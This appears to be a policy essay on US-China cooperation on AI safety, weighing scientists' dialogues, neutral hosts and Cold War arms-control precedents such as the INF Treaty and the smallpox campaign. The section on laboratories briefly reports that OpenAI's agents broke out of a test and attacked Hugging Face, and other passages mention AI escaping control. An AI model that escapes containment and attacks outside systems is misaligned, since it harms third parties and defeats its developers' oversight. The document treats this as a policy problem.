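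- In Shanghai in July 2025, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton joined Yao and others in warning about AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.
- In London in April 2026, they turned to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The London statement is the most specific, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints it in English and Chinese. The scientists expected criminals and other non-state groups with few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to set capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, backed by a legal agreement and not only voluntary promises. They also asked for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

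The focus on non-state groups makes the proposals easier for rivals to accept, because neither has to admit that it fears the other. The scientists also want each leading country to be able to test models itself, which requires no disclosure across borders. This approach leaves the statement with much less to offer on checking what the two governments themselves do.

These bodies are not fully independent of one another. All four founders of IDAIS sit on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the first AI summit. The overlap helps keep definitions consistent, but it also means that the four bodies agree partly because they involve the same people.

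### Effects on governments and laboratories

The best evidence of influence would be a decision that a government or company would not otherwise have made. The mapping exercise comes closest, since a Chinese state body and a Pax Silica member's regulator finished joint technical work, though the United States was not involved.

Chinese leaders have adopted some of the scientists' vocabulary. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by an American institute that warns of extinction from AI. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that a year earlier Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, warned publicly that self-improving AI systems could escape control. People like Zheng can carry ideas from scientists to leaders. But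 MIRI dates Chinese willingness to engage on AI governance to at least 2017, six years before the first IDAIS meeting, so the dialogues may have given Beijing new wording for a position it already held.

They have had no clear effect on American policy. Six weeks after the London statement, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The scheme resembles part of what the scientists wanted, but the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. It was more likely a response to the powerful hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that spring.

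The laboratories' record is discouraging. OpenAI employees contributed to both editions of the Singapore Consensus, and the 2026 edition lists keeping agents inside controlled environments as a priority. In July, two months after the second meeting, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A go-between can improve the methods but has no power over developers' incentives.

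### Dependence, forum shopping and cheap promises

Singapore depends on American chips and Chinese trade, and both powers have ways to punish it. AsiaOne's *Singapore emerging as neutral ground as AI firms navigate Sino-US rivalry* describes how China reportedly barred the founders of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, from leaving China after Meta, an American firm, bought the company. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic. If Singapore vouched for a test of an Anthropic model, Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether it was protecting its investment.

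Defenders can answer that a go-between that depends on both powers has a reason to be fair, since cheating either would hurt it. This argument holds while the dependence is roughly equal. Beijing would have more reason to doubt a go-between's fairness where the United States controls something the go-between cannot replace, such as the most advanced chips. That go-between could still host a conference, but Beijing probably would not trust it to hold secret data.

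Another objection is that rivals can take each issue to whichever forum suits them. The United States can promote Pax Silica and send junior officials to the UN, while China stresses development at the UN and signs up members for WAICO. Neither then has to bargain where it expects to lose. A common technical language reduces the harm, because a test or a definition from Singapore means the same thing in Geneva or Shanghai. Having several forums also gives the two sides a fallback when one closes, but neither advantage gets them to accept an obligation.

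Declarations that bind nobody are also easy to sign. The scientists risk some of their reputation, and perhaps official displeasure at home, but their governments risk nothing. The declarations remain advice unless something like a serious accident makes both governments want an agreement within weeks. The work is most valuable as preparation for that situation, because the governments could start from definitions and thresholds that their own experts had already accepted.

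### The cost of having to choose

American officials drafted a letter, which Reuters saw in August, telling partners that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", according to CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the letter was meant for about a dozen countries, which would lose their place in Pax Silica if they joined the Chinese framework. Chinese officials had reportedly lobbied Southeast Asian governments too, offering "exclusive privileges".

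Southeast Asia already shows how few uncommitted states might remain. Five of ASEAN's eleven members were among WAICO's founders, according to The Straits Times. Fudan University reported that Brunei and Vietnam signed WAICO's agreement on 31 July, and Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica. At most two members, Thailand and Timor-Leste, remain outside both groupings. Few states have joined both, as Kazakhstan has.

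Membership alone has not disqualified anyone, as Singapore's work with CAICT shows. The effect depends on how much the "commitment" covers. If it only keeps members out of WAICO, Singapore can keep inviting Huawei's researchers and comparing rules with Chinese officials. If it also covers technical work with Chinese state bodies, Singapore would have to stop that work, and Beijing would have little reason to accept Singapore as a host.

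The British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes, which helped write the Singapore Consensus, belong to founding members of Pax Silica, as does Singapore's own institute. They are among the few bodies outside the United States and China with experience testing advanced models. If Washington forbade them to work with Chinese counterparts, the states still free to act as go-betweens could host talks, but few could check a test.

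## Whether negotiating from strength produced Cold War arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union, each leading an alliance, negotiated the Cold War's nuclear treaties directly, with only a small role for go-betweens. People who want to build a strong AI coalition before bargaining with China treat these treaties as their best precedent. The claim that negotiating from strength produced arms control can be tested because the record covers more than 40 years, including periods when one side was far ahead and periods when neither was.

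### Acheson's doctrine

Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state from 1949 to 1953, set out the original version of negotiating from strength in speeches in early 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test. Papers Past's *Counter to Possible Soviet Aggression*, a newspaper report from that February, quotes him on creating "situations so strong that out of them can be grown agreement". Within weeks he called these "situations of strength".

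*Summary of the main points concerning the relationship between US and USSR* (Love 1950), a State Department memo, explains Acheson's reasoning. He thought an agreement with Moscow was useless unless it recorded existing facts. His example was Berlin, where the Soviet Union had violated Western rights until the airlift of 1948–49 made obstruction pointless. He believed that weak places tempted Soviet leaders to expand, so no agreement about those places would hold. Once the West had removed the weaknesses, working agreements would follow. Until then he would discuss any open issue, but he saw no good in proposing talks himself, because he expected them to raise false hopes and to bring results only through dangerous concessions.

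In Teaching American History's *Speech at Berkeley, California* (1950), he called on Soviet leaders to accept free elections in Germany, withdraw the forces that kept Eastern European governments in power, and help control atomic weapons. He doubted that they would change until Western progress convinced them that they could not profit from tension. He did not say how much progress that would take, which makes the doctrine hard to refute, because whenever Moscow refused, the doctrine's supporters could conclude that the West was not yet strong enough. Richter, in *Perpetuating the Cold War*, writes that for most of the period each government thought the other understood only strength.

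The Australian scholar Coral Bell studied the doctrine's first decade in *Negotiation from Strength* (1962). According to Kirkus Reviews' review of the book, she thought the phrase appealed to Americans because it blended two ideas, diplomacy as compromise and diplomacy as war by other means. A politician could therefore use it either to promise talks or to put them off. Bell judged that the West's bargaining position was much worse by 1960 than in 1950. In between, the Soviet Union had acquired hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. She did not oppose strength as such. *Power and International Relations* (Ball and Lee, 2014) reports that she applauded President Reagan's handling of Moscow in the 1980s.

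### Monopoly and superiority

The US nuclear lead was never greater than in 1946, when no other country had the bomb. That June, Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN's new atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority to own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would punish violators, and no government could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, wanted every state to destroy its bombs first. In December the commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. Soviet scientists had started up their first reactor days before the vote.

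The plan was generous for a country with a nuclear monopoly. But it asked the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb work, while the United States would keep its bombs for the time being and would always know how to make more. The Soviet Union was so far behind that it had more to gain by catching up, and it tested a bomb in August 1949.

The Soviet Union took much longer to catch up in numbers. In 1962 the United States still had about 25,000 nuclear warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,300. The political scientists Lebow and Stein describe "largely futile" attempts to use nuclear weapons for political ends, and the history of arms control in the 1950s supports their view. In 1955 Moscow rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal, under which each side would fly over the other's territory, because it regarded the flights as spying.

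The best evidence for Acheson's view from these years is Austria. In May 1955, days after West Germany joined NATO, the Soviet Union signed a treaty to withdraw its troops from Austria, one of the settlements Acheson had called for. But Stalin had died two years earlier, and the West got the agreement partly by accepting that Austria would be neutral and stay out of NATO.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 is also a partial success for the doctrine. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Americans were well ahead, and less than a year earlier they had pressed Moscow into removing its missiles from Cuba. Yet the Soviet Union gave up little, because the treaty left out underground tests, and the two superpowers then carried out more tests than they had before it. A ban on underground tests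 would have needed inspections, because instruments could not always tell a test from an earthquake. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, and that both numbers were political judgments. The United States had also made the first move, when President Kennedy promised that it would not test in the atmosphere if others did not.

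In 1964 President Johnson proposed that both sides freeze their missiles and bombers at existing levels, which would have preserved a large American lead. Soviet leaders refused and also objected to the proposed inspections. In 1972, after they had caught up, they accepted a freeze on missile launchers.

### Defence and détente together

By then NATO had moved away from Acheson's order of events. France had left its integrated military structure in 1966, and from 1969 any member could leave the alliance at a year's notice. NATO's *Harmel Report*, an official history, describes how Pierre Harmel, Belgium's foreign minister, proposed that the 15 members reconsider the alliance's purpose. The members disagreed about détente, the relaxation of tension with the Soviet bloc. The British were hopeful and the West Germans sceptical.

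The Harmel Report, which NATO ministers approved in December 1967, gave the alliance two functions, to deter attack and to seek a more stable relationship in which governments could settle the underlying disputes. It calls military security and détente "not contradictory but complementary". Acheson had wanted strength first and agreement later, whereas the report recommended pursuing both at once. It still described collective defence as the necessary condition for détente. Members could make their own approaches to the East but would consult one another so that détente did not split the alliance.

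The Harmel Report mainly affected NATO's own members, whose governments could point to arms talks when voters were tired of the arms race and to weapons when voters feared Moscow. It did not bring Moscow into negotiations. President Johnson had already proposed talks on strategic weapons, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 then delayed them by about a year. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has adopted a second function like NATO's pursuit of talks.

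### Parity, and a lead that Washington kept

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side to two missile defense sites with 100 interceptors at each. A country that could not defend itself against missiles would have good reason not to strike first, and its rival would have less need to build more missiles.

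The two sides were roughly equal, with the Soviet Union ahead in launchers and the United States ahead in warheads and bombers. American strength still helped bring about the ABM Treaty. In 1969 an American missile-defence programme survived in the Senate by a single vote, partly because President Nixon's supporters said he needed something to trade. Soviet leaders also feared that American technology would soon outclass theirs. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. The advantage was useful in the negotiations because the Americans were willing to give most of it up. In 2002, when Russia was much weaker, the United States withdrew from the treaty to build missile defences.

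The United States would not trade away its lead in multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to hit several targets, and SALT I did not limit them. It first flight-tested MIRVs in 1968, five years before the Soviet Union did. In 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a mutual freeze. At the talks, the United States offered to ban testing and deployment but insisted on inspections that Moscow had always refused. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up on the technology.

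The American lead in MIRVs, missiles whose warheads can each hit a different target, is probably the closest Cold War parallel to a lead in AI. The United States knew that the Soviet Union would follow and could have bargained before the weapon spread, but it preferred to keep its advantage. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was deploying MIRVs too, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads, and American officials feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences. Verification had also become harder. Radar and other sensors could observe flight tests, but once testing was complete, satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile.

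The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had more conventional forces in Europe than NATO, including more troops and tanks. The two sides held talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 without reaching an agreement. NATO wanted both sides to reduce to a common ceiling, so that the Pact would cut more, while the Pact wanted cuts that would keep its advantage. They could not agree on the starting figures, because NATO counted over 150,000 more Pact ground troops in central Europe than the Pact did. NATO was fairly united, though France stayed out of the talks. Some Western governments also valued the talks because they gave the US Senate a reason not to bring American troops home, even without a treaty.

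The deadlock ended only after Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, announced in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for an agreement. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe followed in 1990, when the Warsaw Pact was falling apart.

### The INF Treaty

The strongest case for the doctrine is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had the initial advantage. From 1976 it deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any city in Western Europe, while the United States had nothing comparable on the continent.

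In December 1979 NATO responded with its dual-track decision. From late 1983 the United States would station 572 new missiles in five Western European countries: 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing IIs, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. Meanwhile, it would offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons on both sides. The delay gave Soviet leaders time to bargain, but also to see whether Western voters would stop the deployment.

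In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20 and its older equivalents. Many people thought he expected a refusal, since Moscow would be giving up missiles it already had. In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the Swiss mountains, but neither government accepted it. Hundreds of thousands of people in Western Europe marched against the missiles.

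The crisis came in November 1983. From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the steps for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, and Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. A secret American review concluded in 1990 that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Some historians think this exaggerates the danger, because they have found little evidence that top Soviet leaders were alarmed. On 22 November the West German parliament approved the deployment. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks the next day, and Moscow announced that it would put more missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

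For more than a year after the Soviets walked out of arms talks, NATO's policy produced more missiles on both sides and no negotiations, much as the security dilemma would predict. But the alliance held together, and the walkout gained Moscow nothing. In January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power, the Soviet leadership agreed to negotiate again.

Gorbachev then gave up positions his predecessors had defended. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he refused to sign an INF agreement unless Reagan accepted limits on his planned missile defences in space. He dropped that condition in February 1987. He also stopped demanding compensation for British and French missiles, and agreed to scrap the SS-20s in Asia as well as those in Europe. He and Reagan signed the treaty that December.

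By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice, and could keep a permanent post outside one missile plant in the other country for 13 years. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. The treaties on conventional forces and overflights have also broken down, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

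### Why Moscow signed

George H. W. Bush claimed in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked. Against this, Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* cites Gorbachev, his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev and the veteran diplomat Anatoly Dobrynin, who all denied that American military power had intimidated them. Bush was running for re-election, and former Soviet officials were unlikely to admit to being coerced, so the terms of the INF Treaty are better evidence. The Soviet Union accepted something close to the zero option and destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. Gorbachev also wanted the Pershing IIs removed, and NATO could not have offered that in exchange if it had abandoned the deployment.

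Economic weakness is another explanation. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that changes in the structure of global production put material pressure on Moscow, which influenced Soviet policy more than scholars had thought. Supporters of chip controls may find this encouraging, since the controls also aim to keep a rival out of the most advanced production. But the Soviet economy had been falling behind for years, and the reasons went well beyond Western policy.

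Other writers stress ideas. An article on History News Network argues that Gorbachev was ready to reject "peace through strength" as a basis for Soviet policy, and reports that he said his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, doctors and antiwar groups. Reagan's approach changed too, and he was already calling for better relations in January 1984, while Moscow was still boycotting the talks. A New Republic review of a book that credits Reagan's toughness accepts that he helped to end the Cold War but describes him as a very different sort of peacemaker.

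Military strength explains well why the United States had missiles to bargain with and why Moscow returned to the talks. It explains the Soviet concessions of 1987 less well, because Gorbachev's predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko, faced the same deployment and much the same economy without offering anything similar. But Chernenko was in office for only 13 months and might have made concessions eventually.

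The table sets out the whole record.

| Case | Who was ahead | Was the Western side united? | Were talks open? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | US, with a monopoly | Yes, though NATO did not exist yet | Yes | No agreement |
| Years of superiority, 1950s | US | Mostly | On and off | No nuclear limits |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | US | Mostly, but France refused to sign | Yes | Partial ban, no inspections |
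| Missile freeze, 1964 | US | Mostly | Yes | Soviet refusal |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Roughly equal | Yes | Yes | Limits checked by satellite |
| MIRVs, 1969–72 | US | Allies had little say | Yes | No limits, and both sides deployed |
| Conventional forces, 1973–89 | Warsaw Pact | Mostly, without France | Yes | No agreement |
| INF, 1981–83 | USSR | Governments yes, publics divided | Yes, until the walkout | Deployment and a boycott |
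| INF, 1985–87 | USSR in numbers, but with US missiles in place | Yes | Yes | Missiles abolished, with inspections |

The side that was ahead usually offered terms that would keep it ahead, and the other side refused. The most substantive agreements came when the two sides were roughly equal or when each had something it was willing to give up. Nine cases, several of them linked, cannot prove a rule, and defenders of negotiating from strength can fairly argue that strength takes years to have an effect. But the INF case is better evidence for the value of allied cohesion than for the value of a lead. NATO was behind in that class of missile and succeeded because its governments kept to a joint decision that included an offer to negotiate.

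### How inspection can reveal too much

Rivals who both want an agreement may still fail to find a safe way to check it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem, more than mistrust, explains why states have controlled so few weapons. Mistrust alone shouldn't prevent an agreement, because a state can let inspectors see enough to catch any cheating. But inspectors who can see everything also learn how to attack the country they inspect.

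In their formal model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that arming is not worth the risk (transparency). It must also not give the monitoring state such a military advantage that it would do better to attack or start an arms race of its own (security). An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both requirements.

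Suppose the monitoring state wants at least a 60% chance of catching a violation. Its satellites give it 20%, and each site its inspectors can enter adds 10 percentage points, so it needs access to at least four sites. Suppose also that each visit reveals one unit of unrelated military secrets and the inspected state will accept losing at most six. The two states can then agree on four, five or six sites. If each visit reveals two units instead, the inspected state will accept at most three sites, which gives only a 50% chance of detection. The states then reach no agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

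The SALT I and INF talks show two ways to verify an arms agreement. By SALT I, satellites had improved so much since 1964 that each side could check the other without entering its territory. The negotiators also chose to limit launchers, which satellites could see, instead of missiles, which they couldn't. The INF missiles were small and mobile, so the sides needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own plants on those terms.

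The eventual solution was narrower. The banned SS-20 looked much like the SS-25, a permitted missile from the same Soviet factory. American engineers developed a sensor for the factory gate that could tell the two apart without revealing the SS-25's technical details, so each visit gave away fewer secrets. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorganisation. Both developments help explain why Moscow signed, since Gorbachev needed an inspection system he could accept as well as a reason to want the treaty.

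A refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed visits to presidential palaces and to the office that guarded Saddam Hussein. It had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared the Americans would use the inspections to help overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had something to hide.

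The theory does not explain the failure to ban MIRVs as well. The United States asked for inspections that Moscow would not accept, as the theory predicts, but supporters of a freeze argued that a ban on flight tests would have needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman say that belief in superiority does not by itself rule out an agreement, because even a state that wants to stay ahead should prefer to do so at the lowest cost. American leaders seem to have thought the weapon was worth more than a ban.

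### Missiles and software

Some of this carries over to AI. Daley points out that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is large and uses a lot of power. Inspectors could look for these clusters much as satellites looked for missile silos, and governments could require operators to log how they used the chips. The privacy-preserving hardware that the Singapore Consensus calls for would do the job the sensor did at the factory gate, but nobody has yet shown that it would withstand a determined government.

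Other features make AI harder to control. Vaynman and Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has civilian and military uses, to varying degrees. A missile silo has one purpose, but a data centre may serve a chatbot company, a university and an intelligence agency, so an inspector who checks one training run might learn about all three. Daley adds that even brief compliance reports, combined with satellite images and hiring records, could reveal a laboratory's schedule. AI would help with both the checking and the spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the same point about new monitoring technology in general, which can make arms control harder if it reveals more than the agreement requires.

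The limits would also go out of date. A missile's range changes little after its tests, but AI developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same compute, and can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer. A cap on training compute that worked one year might miss a dangerous model the next.

Many strategic arms agreements also depended on each side accepting that it could not win a nuclear war. If a government believes that a lead in AI will bring lasting dominance, Daley argues, it has no reason to join a system that warns its rival. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides in nuclear talks must be open to an agreement before it is worth working out how to enforce one. The United States offered to freeze its lead in 1964 and kept its lead in MIRVs in 1972, so a government that is ahead in AI may well seek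 an agreement that preserves its lead.

Eliminating a missile is also easier to verify than deleting an AI model. Inspectors could watch a crew crush or burn an SS-20, and the Soviet Union would have needed a factory to replace it. A government could delete a model's parameters in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few drives elsewhere. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, with a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, because inspectors who find a violation after someone has copied the model are too late to prevent it.

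## What rivals managed together in the Cold War, and which AI safety work could follow it

The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together on dangers that had little to do with who was ahead. They began in the 1950s, long before they agreed to any limits on their missiles, and neither side loosened its alliance to do so. Some of this work succeeded and some failed badly, and the differences help show which AI safety work the United States and China could take on together now.

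### Smallpox

At the World Health Organization's (WHO) yearly assembly in Minneapolis in May 1958, Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a campaign to eradicate smallpox worldwide. No Soviet delegation had attended since the WHO began ten years earlier, the historian Erez Manela notes in *A Pox on Your Narrative*. Governments welcomed the idea but gave little money for it. In 1966 the WHO's director general, who doubted that anyone could eradicate a disease, drew up a ten-year plan at the assembly's request, costing the organisation $2.4 million a year. The plan needed 58 votes and got 60, according to *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013). D. A. Henderson, an American doctor, ran the campaign.

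The United States at first opposed the smallpox campaign and joined it almost by accident. American officials had agreed to pay for measles vaccination in several West African countries. Henderson expected the measles program to collapse once the aid ended, because a measles dose cost $1.75 and a smallpox dose one or two cents. He suggested combining the two vaccines in 18 countries. President Johnson approved $35 million over five years, more than the WHO planned to spend on smallpox worldwide in ten years.

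The Soviet Union mainly contributed smallpox vaccine. It offered 25 million doses in 1958 and supplied more than 1.5 billion over the next 20 years, for use in 45 countries, according to *40 Years without Smallpox* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2017). Both authors work at Vector, a Russian state laboratory. When Dutch and Canadian laboratories began testing vaccine from many producers, perhaps 80% of it was seriously substandard, but by 1973 all of it met the WHO's requirements. The number of countries where smallpox was endemic fell from 31 in 1967 to five in 1973, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

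According to *Smallpox Eradication*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the campaign succeeded because the WHO acted as facilitator, eradication served each superpower's own interests, and health experts could work fairly independently of politics. It adds that the Cold War prevented cooperation in the early years but later became a major driver of the campaign, because both superpowers wanted influence in poorer countries. American and Soviet doctors had also built up some trust. From 1956 the American virologist Albert Sabin worked with Mikhail Chumakov and other Soviet scientists on an oral polio vaccine, which they tested on 10 million Soviet children, according to *Vaccine Diplomacy*, a history of such exchanges.

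### Keeping the bomb from other countries

The Non-Proliferation Treaty grew out of both superpowers' fear that more countries would get nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Soviet leaders worried most about West Germany. Talks at the Geneva disarmament committee, which the two countries chaired together, stalled over an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews. Moscow thought this would put West German hands on the weapons. After Washington dropped the plan, the two delegations agreed on wording and submitted identical drafts in August 1967. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

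Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five recognised nuclear powers promise not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate on disarmament, but they do not have to open their own sites. The superpowers could therefore support strict inspections that revealed nothing about their own arsenals. They also sometimes shared intelligence. In August 1977 Soviet officials warned Washington that South Africa, which had not joined the treaty, seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence confirmed the preparations, and South Africa abandoned the test under Western pressure.

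Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The alliances deserve some of the credit, because West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection instead of building a bomb. But to get the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States had to give up a plan for sharing nuclear weapons with its allies, and some West German politicians complained bitterly that the superpowers had settled the matter without them.

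### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. It carried text instead of speech to give translators time to be accurate. Operators encrypted messages with a commercial Norwegian machine, so neither country had to reveal its own codes.

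The line proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to help the ship, not to join the war. In 1971 the two governments also promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

At sea, the danger came from American and Soviet crews shadowing and harassing each other. In May 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. It did not limit the number of ships or where they sailed. Naval officers negotiated it and met every year to go through complaints. Breaches were easy to detect because the other ship's crew saw them happen.

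In October 1973, during another Arab–Israeli war, about 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision. The agreement did not prevent deliberate acts, though. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to protest their passage through waters Moscow claimed.

A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

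### Locks on weapons and the Pugwash meetings

In 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. A crew could not arm a locked weapon without a code from higher command. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have threatened American cities, so the United States wanted Soviet weapons to have similar protection and shared the basic designs. The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Cheating was hardly a concern, because a government gained nothing by learning about the locks and not fitting them. China reportedly asked for similar help in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused. Newer locks sat deeper inside the warhead, so explaining them could have revealed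 more of its design.

Scientists from both sides of the Cold War also met directly at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 when 22 of them gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed placing sealed, automatic earthquake recorders in both countries to detect underground nuclear tests. Khrushchev took up the idea that December, although the two governments still could not agree on inspections. In 1964 American participants argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues were sceptical, but the Soviet government accepted limits on such defences in the 1972 ABM Treaty.

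It is hard to say how much the meetings contributed. Soviet authorities chose their country's delegates, and American critics accused the conferences of spreading Soviet propaganda. But because the delegates had official approval, they could reach Soviet leaders, which independent scientists could not have done.

Similar meetings continue between the United States and China. In July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, met Chinese arms control and nuclear security experts near Beijing. Rivalry has "derailed official engagement" on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), so the experts are continuing the discussions themselves.

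### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Both superpowers had reason to fear these weapons, and the United States had already renounced its own in 1969. But the treaty provided no inspectors. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

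Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. They hid much of it in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not settle the question until after President Yeltsin admitted the military's role in 1992. That year a senior official from the programme revealed that the Soviet Union had also developed a highly lethal strain of smallpox as a weapon and stockpiled it, according to Not Even Past, a history site at the University of Texas.

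The Soviet government had therefore helped to rid the world of smallpox while preparing to use it in war. Eradication made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating after 1980 and people lost their immunity. Vector, where Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov work, had been one of the weapons programme's laboratories. Since 1984 only one Russian and one American laboratory have officially held the virus, and both governments keep postponing its destruction.

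From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, site visits and investigations of suspected breaches. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft and left the talks, as Ryan recounts. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss cheating and might expose defensive research and company secrets. Equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and workers can clean it before a visit. An inspector would therefore need a great deal of access to catch a violation, the difficulty Coe and Vaynman describe.

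### Four conditions

The cases suggest four conditions for cooperation between rivals: a shared danger, little military value in what each side reveals, a host both accept, and a way to detect cheating.

| Case | Shared danger | What each side had to reveal | Host | How cheating would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox campaign | A disease that crossed borders | Almost nothing of military value | WHO | Outside tests of vaccine, searches for cases |
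| Non-Proliferation Treaty | More nuclear-armed states | Nothing about the superpowers' own weapons | UN-linked talks, then the atomic energy agency | Inspectors, intelligence |
| Hotline | War through misunderstanding | Only the messages | None needed | Each side's own intelligence |
| Incidents at Sea | Collisions and accidental battles | Little, as ships were in plain view | None needed | Crews saw it |
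| Weapon locks | Unauthorised launch | A simple idea | None needed | Little to gain by cheating |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Disease as a weapon | Nothing under the treaty, much under the protocol | UN-linked talks | No reliable way |

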